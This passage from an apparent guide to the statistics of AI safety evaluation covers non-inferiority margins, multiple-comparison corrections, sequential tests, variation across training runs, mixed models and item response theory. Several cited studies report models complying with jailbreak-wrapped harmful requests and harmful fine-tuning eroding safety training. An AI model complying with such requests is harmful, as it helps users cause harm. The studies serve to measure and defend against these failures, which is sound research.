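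Medical researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. A trial that lacks it will usually fail to show superiority but can still show non-inferiority, because anything that makes the treatments look alike favors a finding of non-inferiority. *Through the looking glass* points out that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check on its own assay sensitivity. The paper reports that the European Medicines Agency suggests adding a placebo group where possible, though this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists.

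AI developers do not have this difficulty, because running a less safe model on test items in a closed setting harms no patients. The developer could also test a version of B from before its safety training. If the results on the 400 items did not clearly differ between that version and B, the items could not be relied on to detect a smaller loss of safety in A.

### Drift from one version to the next

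Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for the next trial, so that efficacy declines over successive trials. The same could happen to models. If each new version is allowed to be almost 1 percentage point worse than the last, ten releases could take the unsafe rate from 9% to nearly 19% without any release failing its test.

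That is the worst case, since real improvements would offset some of the losses. But evidence from medicine gives little reason to rely on margins alone. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not protect against a loss of treatment effect on average. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons between coronary stents or heart valves often allowed the event rate to rise by more than half. It also warns of drift across device generations.

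One remedy is a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends tying margins partly to the original drug's trials against placebo. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* adds that the reference must be well established, because being no worse than an unproven treatment means little. Model developers can go further and rerun an old model on new items, as long as they have kept its weights. They could then require every later version to be within 1 point of B.

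*ReSI* (2026), a method of repeated safety training, uses a fixed reference for a different purpose, which is to keep the model from refusing too many harmless requests. Compliance with such requests may not fall more than 3 points below the original model's. But the check uses only 50 requests and no confidence interval, so the model passes with a net loss of one request and fails with a net loss of two. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release rule that keeps the test sets of all earlier releases and lets accuracy on each drop by at most 5 points. The rule also counts a missing check as a failure, which puts the burden of proof on the new model.

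### Several hazard categories

Suppose again that the 100 scenarios are divided equally among ten hazard categories, and that the developer tests each category separately at the 5% level. If the models are equally safe in every category and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A developer who wants to claim that A is safer in some category must correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, so with ten categories and a threshold of 0.05, each category needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method permits more false positives but limits their expected share among the significant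 results.

Published studies differ in how they handle multiple comparisons. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical language models, applied both Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections to 13 subgroup tests. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) made no correction for three comparisons between models, on the grounds that they were few and planned in advance. Planning prevents researchers from picking the best result afterwards, but three independent tests at the 5% level still have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm when there are no real differences.

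The claim that A is no worse in any category requires A to pass a non-inferiority test in all ten categories. Each test can use the 5% level without correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, A is worse by at least the margin in some category, and it passes the test for that category at most 5% of the time. Requiring A to pass the other nine tests as well can only make a false claim less likely. However, good models often fail this requirement. If A has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it passes all ten only 11% of the time.

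Correcting for multiple comparisons can put users at risk if a model passes whenever the test detects no harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* points out that a stricter threshold for detecting harm makes such a rule easier to pass. With ten scenarios per category, the standard error within a category is about 7 points. If model A is really 10 points worse on fraud, a one-sided test at the 5% level misses the increase 59% of the time, or 88% of the time after a Bonferroni correction.

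The developer's test is too small to show that A is no worse than B in every category. With a margin of 1 point, A's unsafe rate would have to be about 10.6 points lower than B's in each category, which is impossible when B's rate averages 9%. The developer could combine categories or write more scenarios, but if it does neither, it should make no claim about individual categories.

### Checking the results before the test is finished

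The error rates so far assume that the developer analyses the data once. If it instead checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, two equally safe models will appear to differ about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten checks. Testing many candidate models also makes an error more likely. If the developer tests twenty candidates for non-inferiority at the 5% level, each on fresh items, and every candidate is worse by exactly the margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

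A valid sequential test accounts for repeated checks from the start. If the developer plans five equally spaced checks, it can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one. Alternatively, it can set a very strict threshold at the early checks and one close to 0.05 at the last, so that it stops early only for large differences.

Another method lets the developer check after every item. It works like a bet against the hypothesis that A is no safer than B:

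1. Start with a stake of 1 and test the items in random order.
2. When only B fails an item, multiply the stake by 4/3. When only A fails, multiply it by 2/3. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
3. Declare A safer if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the models are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, as in McNemar's test, so the stake stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer checks. If all 400 items were independent, the 22 disagreements in A's favour and 10 in B's would bring the stake to 9.7, so the developer could not yet call A safer but could keep testing. Because the items are clustered, each bet should cover a whole scenario.

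Extending a test partway through needs particular care when the aim is to show that a model is no worse. The EMA warns that recalculating the sample size during a non-inferiority or equivalence trial can substantially raise the false positive rate, even if the people recalculating it don't know which patients received which treatment. The FDA is more open to increasing the sample at planned checks.

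### Should the developer test a null hypothesis at all?

The developer could instead use a Bayesian analysis, as described above for small samples. With a prior that treats all differences as equally likely, the probability is 82% that A is safer by more than 1 point, 15% that the models are within 1 point of each other, and 3.6% that A is worse by more than 1 point. The developer can answer all of its questions from these probabilities, without the risk of a result that is only "not significant".

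The developer can then compare the expected consequences of its options. If an increase in the unsafe rate matters as much as an equal decrease, and changing models has no drawbacks of its own, the developer should release A, because A's expected rate is 3 points lower. If increases matter more, the developer has to weigh the expected increase (0.09 points, averaged over all the possibilities) against the expected decrease (3.09 points). Releasing A is still better unless an increase matters about 34 times as much as an equal decrease. On this view, a 5% threshold is an arbitrary substitute for a judgement the developer ought to make openly about how much each consequence matters.

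The usual reply is that the developer has an interest in choosing a favourable prior. With the flat prior, the probability that A is worse by more than 1 point is 3.6%, the same as the p-value of the non-inferiority test, so A would pass both analyses under a 5% limit. A more sceptical analyst might expect new versions to differ little from old ones and use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. That prior shrinks the estimated improvement to 1.3 points and raises the probability that A is worse by more than 1 point to 5.8%, so A would fail.

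A fixed test with a margin set in advance limits how often bad models pass, whatever the developer believes about them. This matters most to outsiders, who can't check the developer's reasons for a prior. The FDA permits Bayesian non-inferiority trials in principle, but in 2016 it had little experience with them and advised companies to discuss their plans with the agency early. A developer making an internal decision has more reason to use the Bayesian analysis, though it still has to decide how much extra harm is too much.

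## When must models be resampled as well as items?

Every interval for A and B so far treats the two models as fixed and accounts only for how the result would vary with different items. That is enough for a company deciding whether to replace B with A, because users will get exactly the weights that the company tested. A researcher who claims that A's training method produces safer models needs an interval that also accounts for variation in the weights, because the same method could have produced different ones.

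| Claim | Example | What the study must sample |
|---|---|---|
| About checkpoints | "Model A is safer than model B." | Items |
| About methods | "A's training method gives safer models than B's." | Items and training runs |
| About classes | "Open-weight models are less safe than closed ones." | Items and models |

If a claim is about a training method, each training run counts as one observation of that method, no matter how precisely 400 test items measure the resulting model.

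### Three runs of each method

Suppose the developer trains three models with A's method and three with B's. Within each method, it varies only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. It tests each model on so many items that we can treat the unsafe rates as exact. The rates are 4%, 6% and 8% for A's method, and 7%, 9% and 11% for B's.

The averages are 6% and 9%, so the difference is again −3 percentage points. Each set of three rates has a standard deviation of 2 points:

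standard error = √( 2²/3 + 2²/3 ) = 1.63 points

With six runs, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval is −7.5 to +1.5, and the p-value is 0.14. Adding items cannot narrow this interval, because the rates are already exact.

Claims about the individual checkpoints are certain in this example, so we know that the model with a rate of 4% is safer than the one with 7%. But there are nine ways to pair one of A's runs with one of B's, and in one of them (8% against 7%) B's method looks safer. A developer who trained one model with each method could have ended up with any of the nine pairs, and could not have learned about the other eight from its data.

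Pooling the responses from all the runs ignores the variation between runs. If each model had answered 400 items, the developer would have 1,200 responses per method. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.07 points and an interval of −5.1 to −0.9, which would wrongly make A's method look clearly safer. With five runs per method and the same averages and spread, the correct interval would be −5.9 to −0.1.

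### Four sources of variance

When the rates are not exact, the variance of the difference between two methods has four terms:

variance = 2σ²(run)/R + σ²(item)/n + 2σ²(run × item)/(R·n) + 2σ²(response)/(R·n·K)

R is the number of runs per method, n is the number of independent items, and K is the number of responses each model gives to each item. The formula assumes that every model answers the same items and that the two methods are equally variable. If the items are clustered, n is closer to the number of scenarios.

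| Term | What varies | More runs | More items | More responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A method's overall unsafe rate, from run to run | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Item | The average gap between the methods, from item to item | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Run-by-item | Each run's own weak spots | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Response | The luck of a single try | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |

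Any difficulty that an item poses equally to both methods cancels, as in the paired comparison of A and B.

In the invented example, the standard error for the two checkpoints was 2.23 points after allowing for clustering, so the variance was 5.0. That variance includes the last three terms for one run of each method. If runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the first term adds 8.0 to it.

| Runs per method | Scenarios | Run variance | Other variance | Standard error |
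|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 400 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 8.0 | 0 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 to 5.0 | 2.1 to 2.8 points |
| 3 | Unlimited | 2.7 | 0 | 1.6 points |

Quadrupling the scenarios barely helps a developer with one run of each method. The fourth row gives a range because more runs reduce the run-by-item and response terms but not the item term, and the example gives only the total of these terms, 5.0.

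A developer with several runs might calculate the standard error from the run averages, as in the first calculation. If all the models answered the same items, the spread of those averages includes every term except the item term, so the interval applies to new runs tested on the same items.

### What psychologists do with two samples

AI evaluators tend to sample many items but treat one training run as if it represented the whole training method. This is the reverse of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which psychologists ignore the variation that comes from their choice of words. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) calls the psychologists' problem "pervasive but largely ignored" and proposes a general solution for studies that sample both participants and stimuli.

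Their solution is a mixed model, which estimates a separate variance for each source of chance variation (the next section explains how to fit one). Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out which variances enter the standard error in each possible design. Comparing two training methods has the same design as their example in which one group of participants judges faces while mentally occupied and a different group judges the same faces while undistracted. Training runs correspond to participants, and items correspond to faces. Each run uses only one method, so a run that happens to be unsafe overall shifts that method's average without a matching shift in the other's.

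Variation between base models can cancel if the developer applies both methods to the same ones. A base model that is unusually prone to failure then affects both averages, and only variation in the gap from one base to another counts as error. Suppose each method is run once on each of three bases, and the two methods' failure rates are 4% and 7% on the first base, 6% and 9% on the second, and 8% and 11% on the third. The gap is −3 points every time, which is much stronger evidence than the unpaired interval provides. If the pairs are instead 4% and 9%, 6% and 7%, and 8% and 11%, the gaps are −5, −1 and −3, and the paired interval is −8.0 to +2.0. This is wider than the unpaired interval because three gaps give a poorer estimate of the spread than six rates do.

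Enlarging only one of the two samples has a limited effect. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when every participant sees every stimulus, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a maximum, which may be low if there are few stimuli. When methods are compared over several runs, the number of runs usually sets the limit. If the true difference is 3 points and runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per method would detect the difference only about 29% of the time, even with unlimited items.

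### The two-way bootstrap

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that created it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, with different seeds, and designed a bootstrap that resamples runs and items together. For two methods with separate runs, it works as follows:

1. For each method, make a grid with one row per run and one column per item.
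2. Draw rows at random with replacement, separately for each method, until each new grid has as many rows as the original.
3. Draw columns with replacement in the same way, using the same columns for both methods.
4. Average each new grid and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat the draws, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the differences gives the interval, and the share of them that favour the wrong method gives a one-sided p-value.

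If the two methods share base models, the second step must draw the same base models for both. If each base model has several fine-tuned versions, the analyst averages over all versions of a base model each time it is drawn.

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias. They measured how closely the models' errors in linking pronouns to 60 occupations followed the actual share of women and men in those jobs. Accuracy hardly changed from seed to seed, but the correlation that measured bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. One remedy was to swap the gendered pronouns in some of the training text. Swapping them from the start of training, instead of in a short extra phase at the end, lowered the correlation from 0.256 to 0.192. The p-value for this improvement depended on what the bootstrap resampled:

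| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Runs and occupations | 0.132 |

An analyst who ignored the choice of occupations would have reported a clear improvement. The extra phase itself lowered the correlation by 0.162 compared with no swapping (p = 0.001). The models in that comparison could be paired because each treated model continued from one of the untreated models.

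The mathematical justification for the bootstrap requires many runs as well as many items. For the three exact rates per method above, the bootstrap interval is −5.7 to −0.3, which excludes zero, while the t interval is −7.5 to +1.5, which includes it. Three draws from three runs often repeat the same run, and the resampled averages vary too little. The t interval is the better choice with so few runs.

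### How much do training runs differ?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* provides the most detailed evidence on safety, from 150 small models. The researchers took base models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes, and gave each one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 16% to 59% for the pretraining run.

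One model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, and the recipes' own averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. About half the variance therefore arose by chance among models trained with the same recipe. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the typical error fell to 2.0 points.

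The sampling unit is the training run rather than the seed, because training again from the same seed can produce a different model. The researchers pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. Across prompts, the new models' failure rates correlated at about 0.84 with the original's and with each other's, barely higher than the 0.81 for runs with different seeds and far below the 0.98 for two safety-trained copies of one base model. Small variations in how graphics processors carry out the calculations were enough to change which prompts the model tended to fail on.

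The results of fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, also vary from run to run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed, though some of that range probably came from chance in the responses. Fine-tuning raised the rate substantially in every combination, so the effect was visible despite this variation. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusal training, compared two seeds for each of three recipes. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless ones, though two seeds give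 only a rough idea of the spread.

Outside safety research, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report.

None of these figures applies directly to a model with an unsafe rate of 6%, because rates near the middle of the scale can vary more than rates near zero. In the study of 150 models, the average failure rate was 53% by the automated grader's labels, or 28% after correction for its mistakes.

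The word "seed" can also refer to a setting that controls how a finished model picks its words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) uses seeds of this kind and reports that models switched between refusing and complying 7.8% of the time at the lowest randomness setting and 19.4% at a setting of 1.0. Varying these seeds measures the response term of the formula but gives no information about other training runs.

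### Two ways to report a trained model

Abouzahra studied agents that had to suspend actions that were no longer justified, and fine-tuned one small model with three differently worded system prompts, using a single run for each. On one set of scenarios, the version whose prompt named the procedure agreed with the reference policy 4.1 percentage points more often than the version with a neutral prompt, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.7. Abouzahra still does not claim that naming the procedure helps, because the interval accounts for variation across evaluation cases for these checkpoints but not for variation across training seeds.

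A much larger difference in the same experiment is harder to attribute to chance. The version trained on the original set of examples wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support, while the three versions trained on a richer set withdrew none or one. Two earlier models trained on the original set had made the same mistake 15 and 16 times. Abouzahra considers a seed effect unlikely but presents this as a judgement, because the variation between seeds can't be estimated from one run of each version. This caution is right, but repeating the runs would have been easy. All four versions together took 13.6 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs of each would have taken about 68 hours.

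In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the training run as the unit of analysis. They tested whether a model that learns from harmful examples before its safety training keeps traces of them afterwards. For each of three model sizes, they completed three training runs with the harmful examples and three without. Their main measurement used 800 prompts per model, but they calculated the intervals from the three run averages. With three averages, the t multiplier is 4.30, so the intervals are wide.

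They also trained the finished models on harmful examples again and counted how often they carried out harmful requests. After 200 such examples, the results for two of the sizes were:

| Model size | Harmful examples earlier | No harmful examples earlier | Standard deviations between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 44.8% | 32.9% | 1.3 and 2.7 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 47.3% | 43.3% | 7.9 and 7.2 points |

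If we treat the runs as unpaired, the interval for the difference is about 7 to 17 points for the smaller model and −13 to +21 for the larger. Intervals calculated from the prompts alone would have hidden how weak the result for the larger model is. Before the final harmful training, when every rate was below 1%, the standard deviation between runs never exceeded half a point, which confirms that the run term depends heavily on the unsafe rate. All the runs at a given size started from the same published model, so the results do not cover variation in pretraining.

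### When nobody can afford a second run

One objection to resampling models is that the developer of a frontier model cannot train it three times. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours, and frontier models require far more.

A developer can repeat the comparison with smaller models and assume that runs vary by a similar amount at full size. If the small runs suggested a standard deviation of 2 points, two methods with one large run each would have to differ by more than 5.5 points to exceed what chance would normally produce, even if each model's rate were known exactly. The assumption is strong. In the same study, runs with different seeds had different weak spots at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

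Repeating only the safety training takes much less compute, because all the copies share one base model, but it misses the variation from pretraining. In that study the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance and the safety-training seed for 19%, so repeating only the safety training would have captured less than two fifths of the chance variation within a recipe. The share could be higher in practice, because the safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples, and developers often use reinforcement learning, which adds its own randomness. If the developer has changed only the safety training, repeating that stage is enough for a claim about the change's effect on this base model.

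If a developer can repeat the new method but has only one checkpoint of the old model, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the new method and checking whether the old model's score falls inside it. With A's rates of 4%, 6% and 8%, that interval runs from 1% to 11%. A single model B with a rate of 9% falls inside it, so A's method could be no better than B on average. Even if B's rate had been 15%, the conclusion would apply only to that model, not to the method that produced it.

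The developer can also limit its claim to checkpoint A. Sampling items is enough for deciding whether to release A, because users receive only that checkpoint and not the models that other seeds would have produced. Training runs with other seeds matter when the developer publishes A's method as an improvement, chooses it for the next model, or retrains A and relies on the old test results.

### Classes of related models

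A claim that open-weight models are less safe than closed ones requires a sample of models from each class. Testing one open-weight model on 10,000 items would provide a lot of evidence about that model's safety but very little about the safety of open-weight models in general.

Models are also rarely independent, because developers often build new ones by fine-tuning a published base. In the study of 150 models, two models with the same base shared both the data recipe and the pretraining run, which together accounted for 81% of the variance in failure rates, giving an intraclass correlation of 0.81. If a study tests 12 open-weight models, six from each of two bases, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.81, or about 5, so the 12 models provide only as much information as about 2.4 independent ones. The correlation is probably lower when different companies fine-tune the same base, because they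 use different safety data, whereas models with the same base in the study differed only in the order of the examples. But the analyst should still cluster by base model, and possibly by developer.

The class of models also needs a definition. If the claim covers only the ten most widely used open-weight models of October 2026 and the study tests all ten, the choice of models adds no sampling error. A claim about open-weight models in general includes future ones, and today's ten are not a random sample of that larger class. The analyst must also choose whether to average over models or users, since one popular model may answer most of the requests. Neither average shows that publishing the weights causes the difference, because open-weight models may also be smaller or come from companies that spend less on safety training.

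### Models that change under one name

Many evaluators test hosted models, which run on the provider's servers and which users access by name. The provider can replace the weights, system prompt or safety filters without changing the name. The same name can therefore refer to different models on different days, and the evaluator may not know that the model has changed.

Suppose B's provider updates it halfway through a test and its unsafe rate falls from 9% to 5%. The evaluator would measure about 7%, a rate that neither version has. If the evaluator sent the single requests before the update and the long conversations after it, they might also conclude that B is safer in long conversations than on single requests. Collecting more responses would narrow the confidence interval without correcting these errors, because the interval is calculated as if all the responses came from one model.

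An evaluator can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, and by sending each item to A and B at nearly the same time. Repeating a fixed set of items at the start and end of the test can reveal a large change. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* suggests a more sensitive check based on patterns of failure. In that study, the pattern across 20 responses to each of 50 random prompts correctly identified a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time. This worked because repeating the safety training left the pattern almost unchanged, so the check might miss an update that altered only the safety training.

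An evaluator who wants to compare the services that users know as A and B over a whole year has to sample dates as well as items, repeating the test on dates spread across the year, because a test on one day gives only a single observation of each service's year. A report on a one-day test should give the date and the exact versions tested, and its claims should cover only those versions.

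## What does a joint statistical model of items and models add?

Pairing, clustering and repeated training runs each changed the standard error of A's 3-point advantage, and each needed its own correction. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) accounts for all three together. In it, the chance of each response depends on several factors, such as the AI model, the item and the scenario, whose effects are all estimated at once. For a simple comparison of A with B, a GLMM gives nearly the same answer as McNemar's test. It is more useful when many AI models have answered many items, because it can then show how the items differ and whether "safer" is one quantity or several.

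### Building the model for A and B

A GLMM adds up influences, but a sum can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The logistic curve converts one into the other:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Here p is the chance of an unsafe response and η is the sum. A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance, and −2.31 gives 9%. The sum η equals log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so analysts say it is on the log-odds scale.

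The simplest version has one term for each AI model, −2.75 for A and −2.31 for B, which only restates their rates of 6% and 9%. The next version adds a random effect for each item:

η = βₘ + uᵢ

The term βₘ is specific to AI model m, and uᵢ describes how readily item i elicits unsafe responses. The GLMM treats the uᵢ as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, so its conclusions extend to untested items.

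If we treat the 400 items as independent, the best-fitting values are −5.70 for A, −4.91 for B, and a standard deviation of 3.2 for the items. The gap between A and B is −0.79 on every item, but its effect on the unsafe rate depends on the item:

| Item | B's unsafe rate | A's unsafe rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (u = 0) | 0.7% | 0.3% | −0.4 points |
| One standard deviation riskier | 15.3% | 7.6% | −7.7 points |
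| Two standard deviations riskier | 81.6% | 66.8% | −14.8 points |
| Average over all items | 9% | 6% | −3 points |

A developer should therefore convert the result back to unsafe rates before using it in a decision. A gives two thirds as many unsafe responses as B, but a reader could easily think it gives fewer than half as many, because the gap of −0.79 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.45. The correct conversion averages each model's unsafe rate over the whole range of items, and only the difference between those averages can be compared with a margin of 1 percentage point. Using only the typical item in the formula understates the improvement, at 0.4 percentage points.

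Some studies report odds ratios and leave the conversion to the reader, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which used a random effect for each prompt, does for its yes-or-no outcomes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, instead used its fitted model to predict results for each participant and task, then calculated ratios of success rates.

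The odds ratio of 0.45 is 10/22, the number of items that only A failed divided by the number that only B failed. Its p-value is about 0.04, close to the 0.034 from McNemar's test. With one response per item from each of two AI models, the GLMM adds no information about the comparison beyond what the 32 disagreements provide.

### Scenarios and the term that is easy to forget

The 400 items come from 100 scenarios, so the GLMM needs two more terms:

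η = βₘ + uᵢ + vₛ + wₘₛ

The random effect vₛ makes all four wordings of scenario s riskier or safer for both AI models. The random effect wₘₛ lets the gap between A and B differ from one scenario to the next. An analyst could add a similar term for each combination of AI model and item, but would need several responses to each item to separate that term from the randomness of a single response.

Leaving out wₘₛ makes the interval too narrow, even if the GLMM includes vₛ. Because vₛ affects both AI models equally, the GLMM would still treat the 32 disagreements as independent coin tosses and give a p-value of about 0.04. With moderate clustering of the paired differences, the clustered standard error gave a p-value of 0.18.

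*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes terms of this kind in an analysis of 54 AI models on nine benchmarks with 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). It notes that such interactions can change the ranking even when each AI model's average effect stays the same. A GLMM can also include crossed random effects for items and training runs, as *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does for 72 runs. The analyst has to decide which terms are random. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which asked language models the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, treats the papers as random and the questions as fixed.

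### NIST's test on 22 AI models

Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to simulated data and to their benchmark results for 22 AI models. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave the narrowest intervals, followed by averaging several responses per question, then using one response per question. The GLMM's intervals are probably narrower because it pools the answers of all 22 AI models to estimate how much the questions vary.

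The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the form above, the item effects must follow a bell curve, and the influences must add up on the log-odds scale. NIST notes that GLMMs provide some means of checking their assumptions. One common check is to simulate data from the fitted GLMM and compare them with the real data, for example on the number of items that every AI model fails. The invented example is too small for such a check. Its GLMM for independent items has three unknowns and the table of results has three free counts, so the GLMM would fit perfectly even if its assumptions were false.

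NIST also used the GLMM to learn about the benchmarks. The AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their errors followed different patterns. On word problems about simple tables, the models tended to answer a given question consistently, but their performance varied a lot between questions. On a test of logical validity, their performance was similar across questions, but their answers to a given question were less consistent. In a safety test, the first pattern would suggest particular weak spots that a developer could look for, while the second would suggest that almost any request might occasionally get an unsafe response.

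### Shrinkage and HiBayES

A GLMM can also estimate a rate for each hazard category, and it pulls these estimates towards the overall rate. This is shrinkage. In a simplified form:

shrunken rate = overall rate + [ τ² / (τ² + SE²) ] × (category's rate − overall rate)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across categories, and SE is the standard error of one category's measured rate. Suppose model A fails 6 of the 40 fraud items (15%) and 6% of all items. If τ is 3 points and the items are independent, SE is about 3.8 points and the shrunken rate is 9.5%. With 400 fraud items and the same 15% failure rate, the shrunken rate would be 13.8%.

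Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, because the most extreme categories are usually extreme partly by chance. But if A really does unusually badly on fraud items, shrinkage understates the problem. A developer worried about the worst category should look at the unshrunken rates too.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, for fitting hierarchical models by Bayesian methods. These models nest benchmarks within subject areas and subject areas within AI models, with shrinkage at each level. Luettgau and colleagues say that such a model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. However, the protection against false positives comes from shrinkage rather than from estimating everything at once, so it depends on how much shrinkage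 the prior and the data produce.

Their own example shows how strong a prior can be. They call their priors mildly informative, but one gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subject areas is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. This hardly mattered with thousands of responses, but with 40 fraud items, a standard deviation of 0.2 would pull A's 15% down to about 7%.

Luettgau and colleagues applied the framework to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. They warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their intervals and could lead to overconfidence, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. The hierarchical model's 95% intervals are no wider than the conventional ones. For coding, the hierarchical interval is 44% to 49% and the conventional one is 44% to 50%. For reasoning,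 both are 83% to 85%.

Their rule for equivalence is also weak. They conclude that two AI models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose B fails 9% of 4,000 independent items, with an interval of 8.1% to 9.9%, and a new model fails 2 of 20, with a Bayesian interval of about 3% to 30%. Under this rule the two are equivalent, although the new model could fail three times as often as B. Using a non-inferiority margin avoids this mistake.

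The framework does better on agent tasks. The researchers ran four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks, with about ten tries per task and several levels of reasoning effort for two of the models. Most tasks were solved either every time or never, so ten tries at a task gave little more information than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1,565 attempts. At a success rate of 50%, treating these as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while counting only the 165 tasks would give 3.9. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between tasks, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the work, reports that more reasoning effort helped some of the AI models.

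### Item response theory

Psychologists who design school and aptitude tests use a close relative of the GLMM called item response theory. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance that AI model m responds safely to item j:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

The AI model's ability, θₘ, is its position on a hidden scale of safety. An item's difficulty, bⱼ, is the ability at which an AI model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The item's discrimination, aⱼ, describes how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. If every item had the same discrimination, the joint model would be the GLMM with a term for each AI model and each item.

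Take two AI models half a unit below and half a unit above an item's difficulty. With a discrimination of 0.5, they respond safely 44% and 56% of the time, so the item barely separates them. With a discrimination of 3, the figures are 18% and 82%. The formula for an item's information combines both properties:

information = aⱼ² × P × (1 − P)

When the chance of a safe response is 50%, the second item provides 36 times as much information as the first. Evaluators may therefore be able to replace a long test with a few well-chosen items.

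Abilities, like other log-odds, need to be converted back to probabilities. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, they report that AI models with similar-looking safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five units of ability. The models' rates of unsafe responses still differ by only 4.2 percentage points. The higher score also reflects a single unsafe response, so the ability calculated from it is very uncertain.

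### Is safety one quantity?

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated one ability per benchmark for each AI model, then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between the abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance among 134 AI models, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

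| Factor | Benchmarks | How responses were graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

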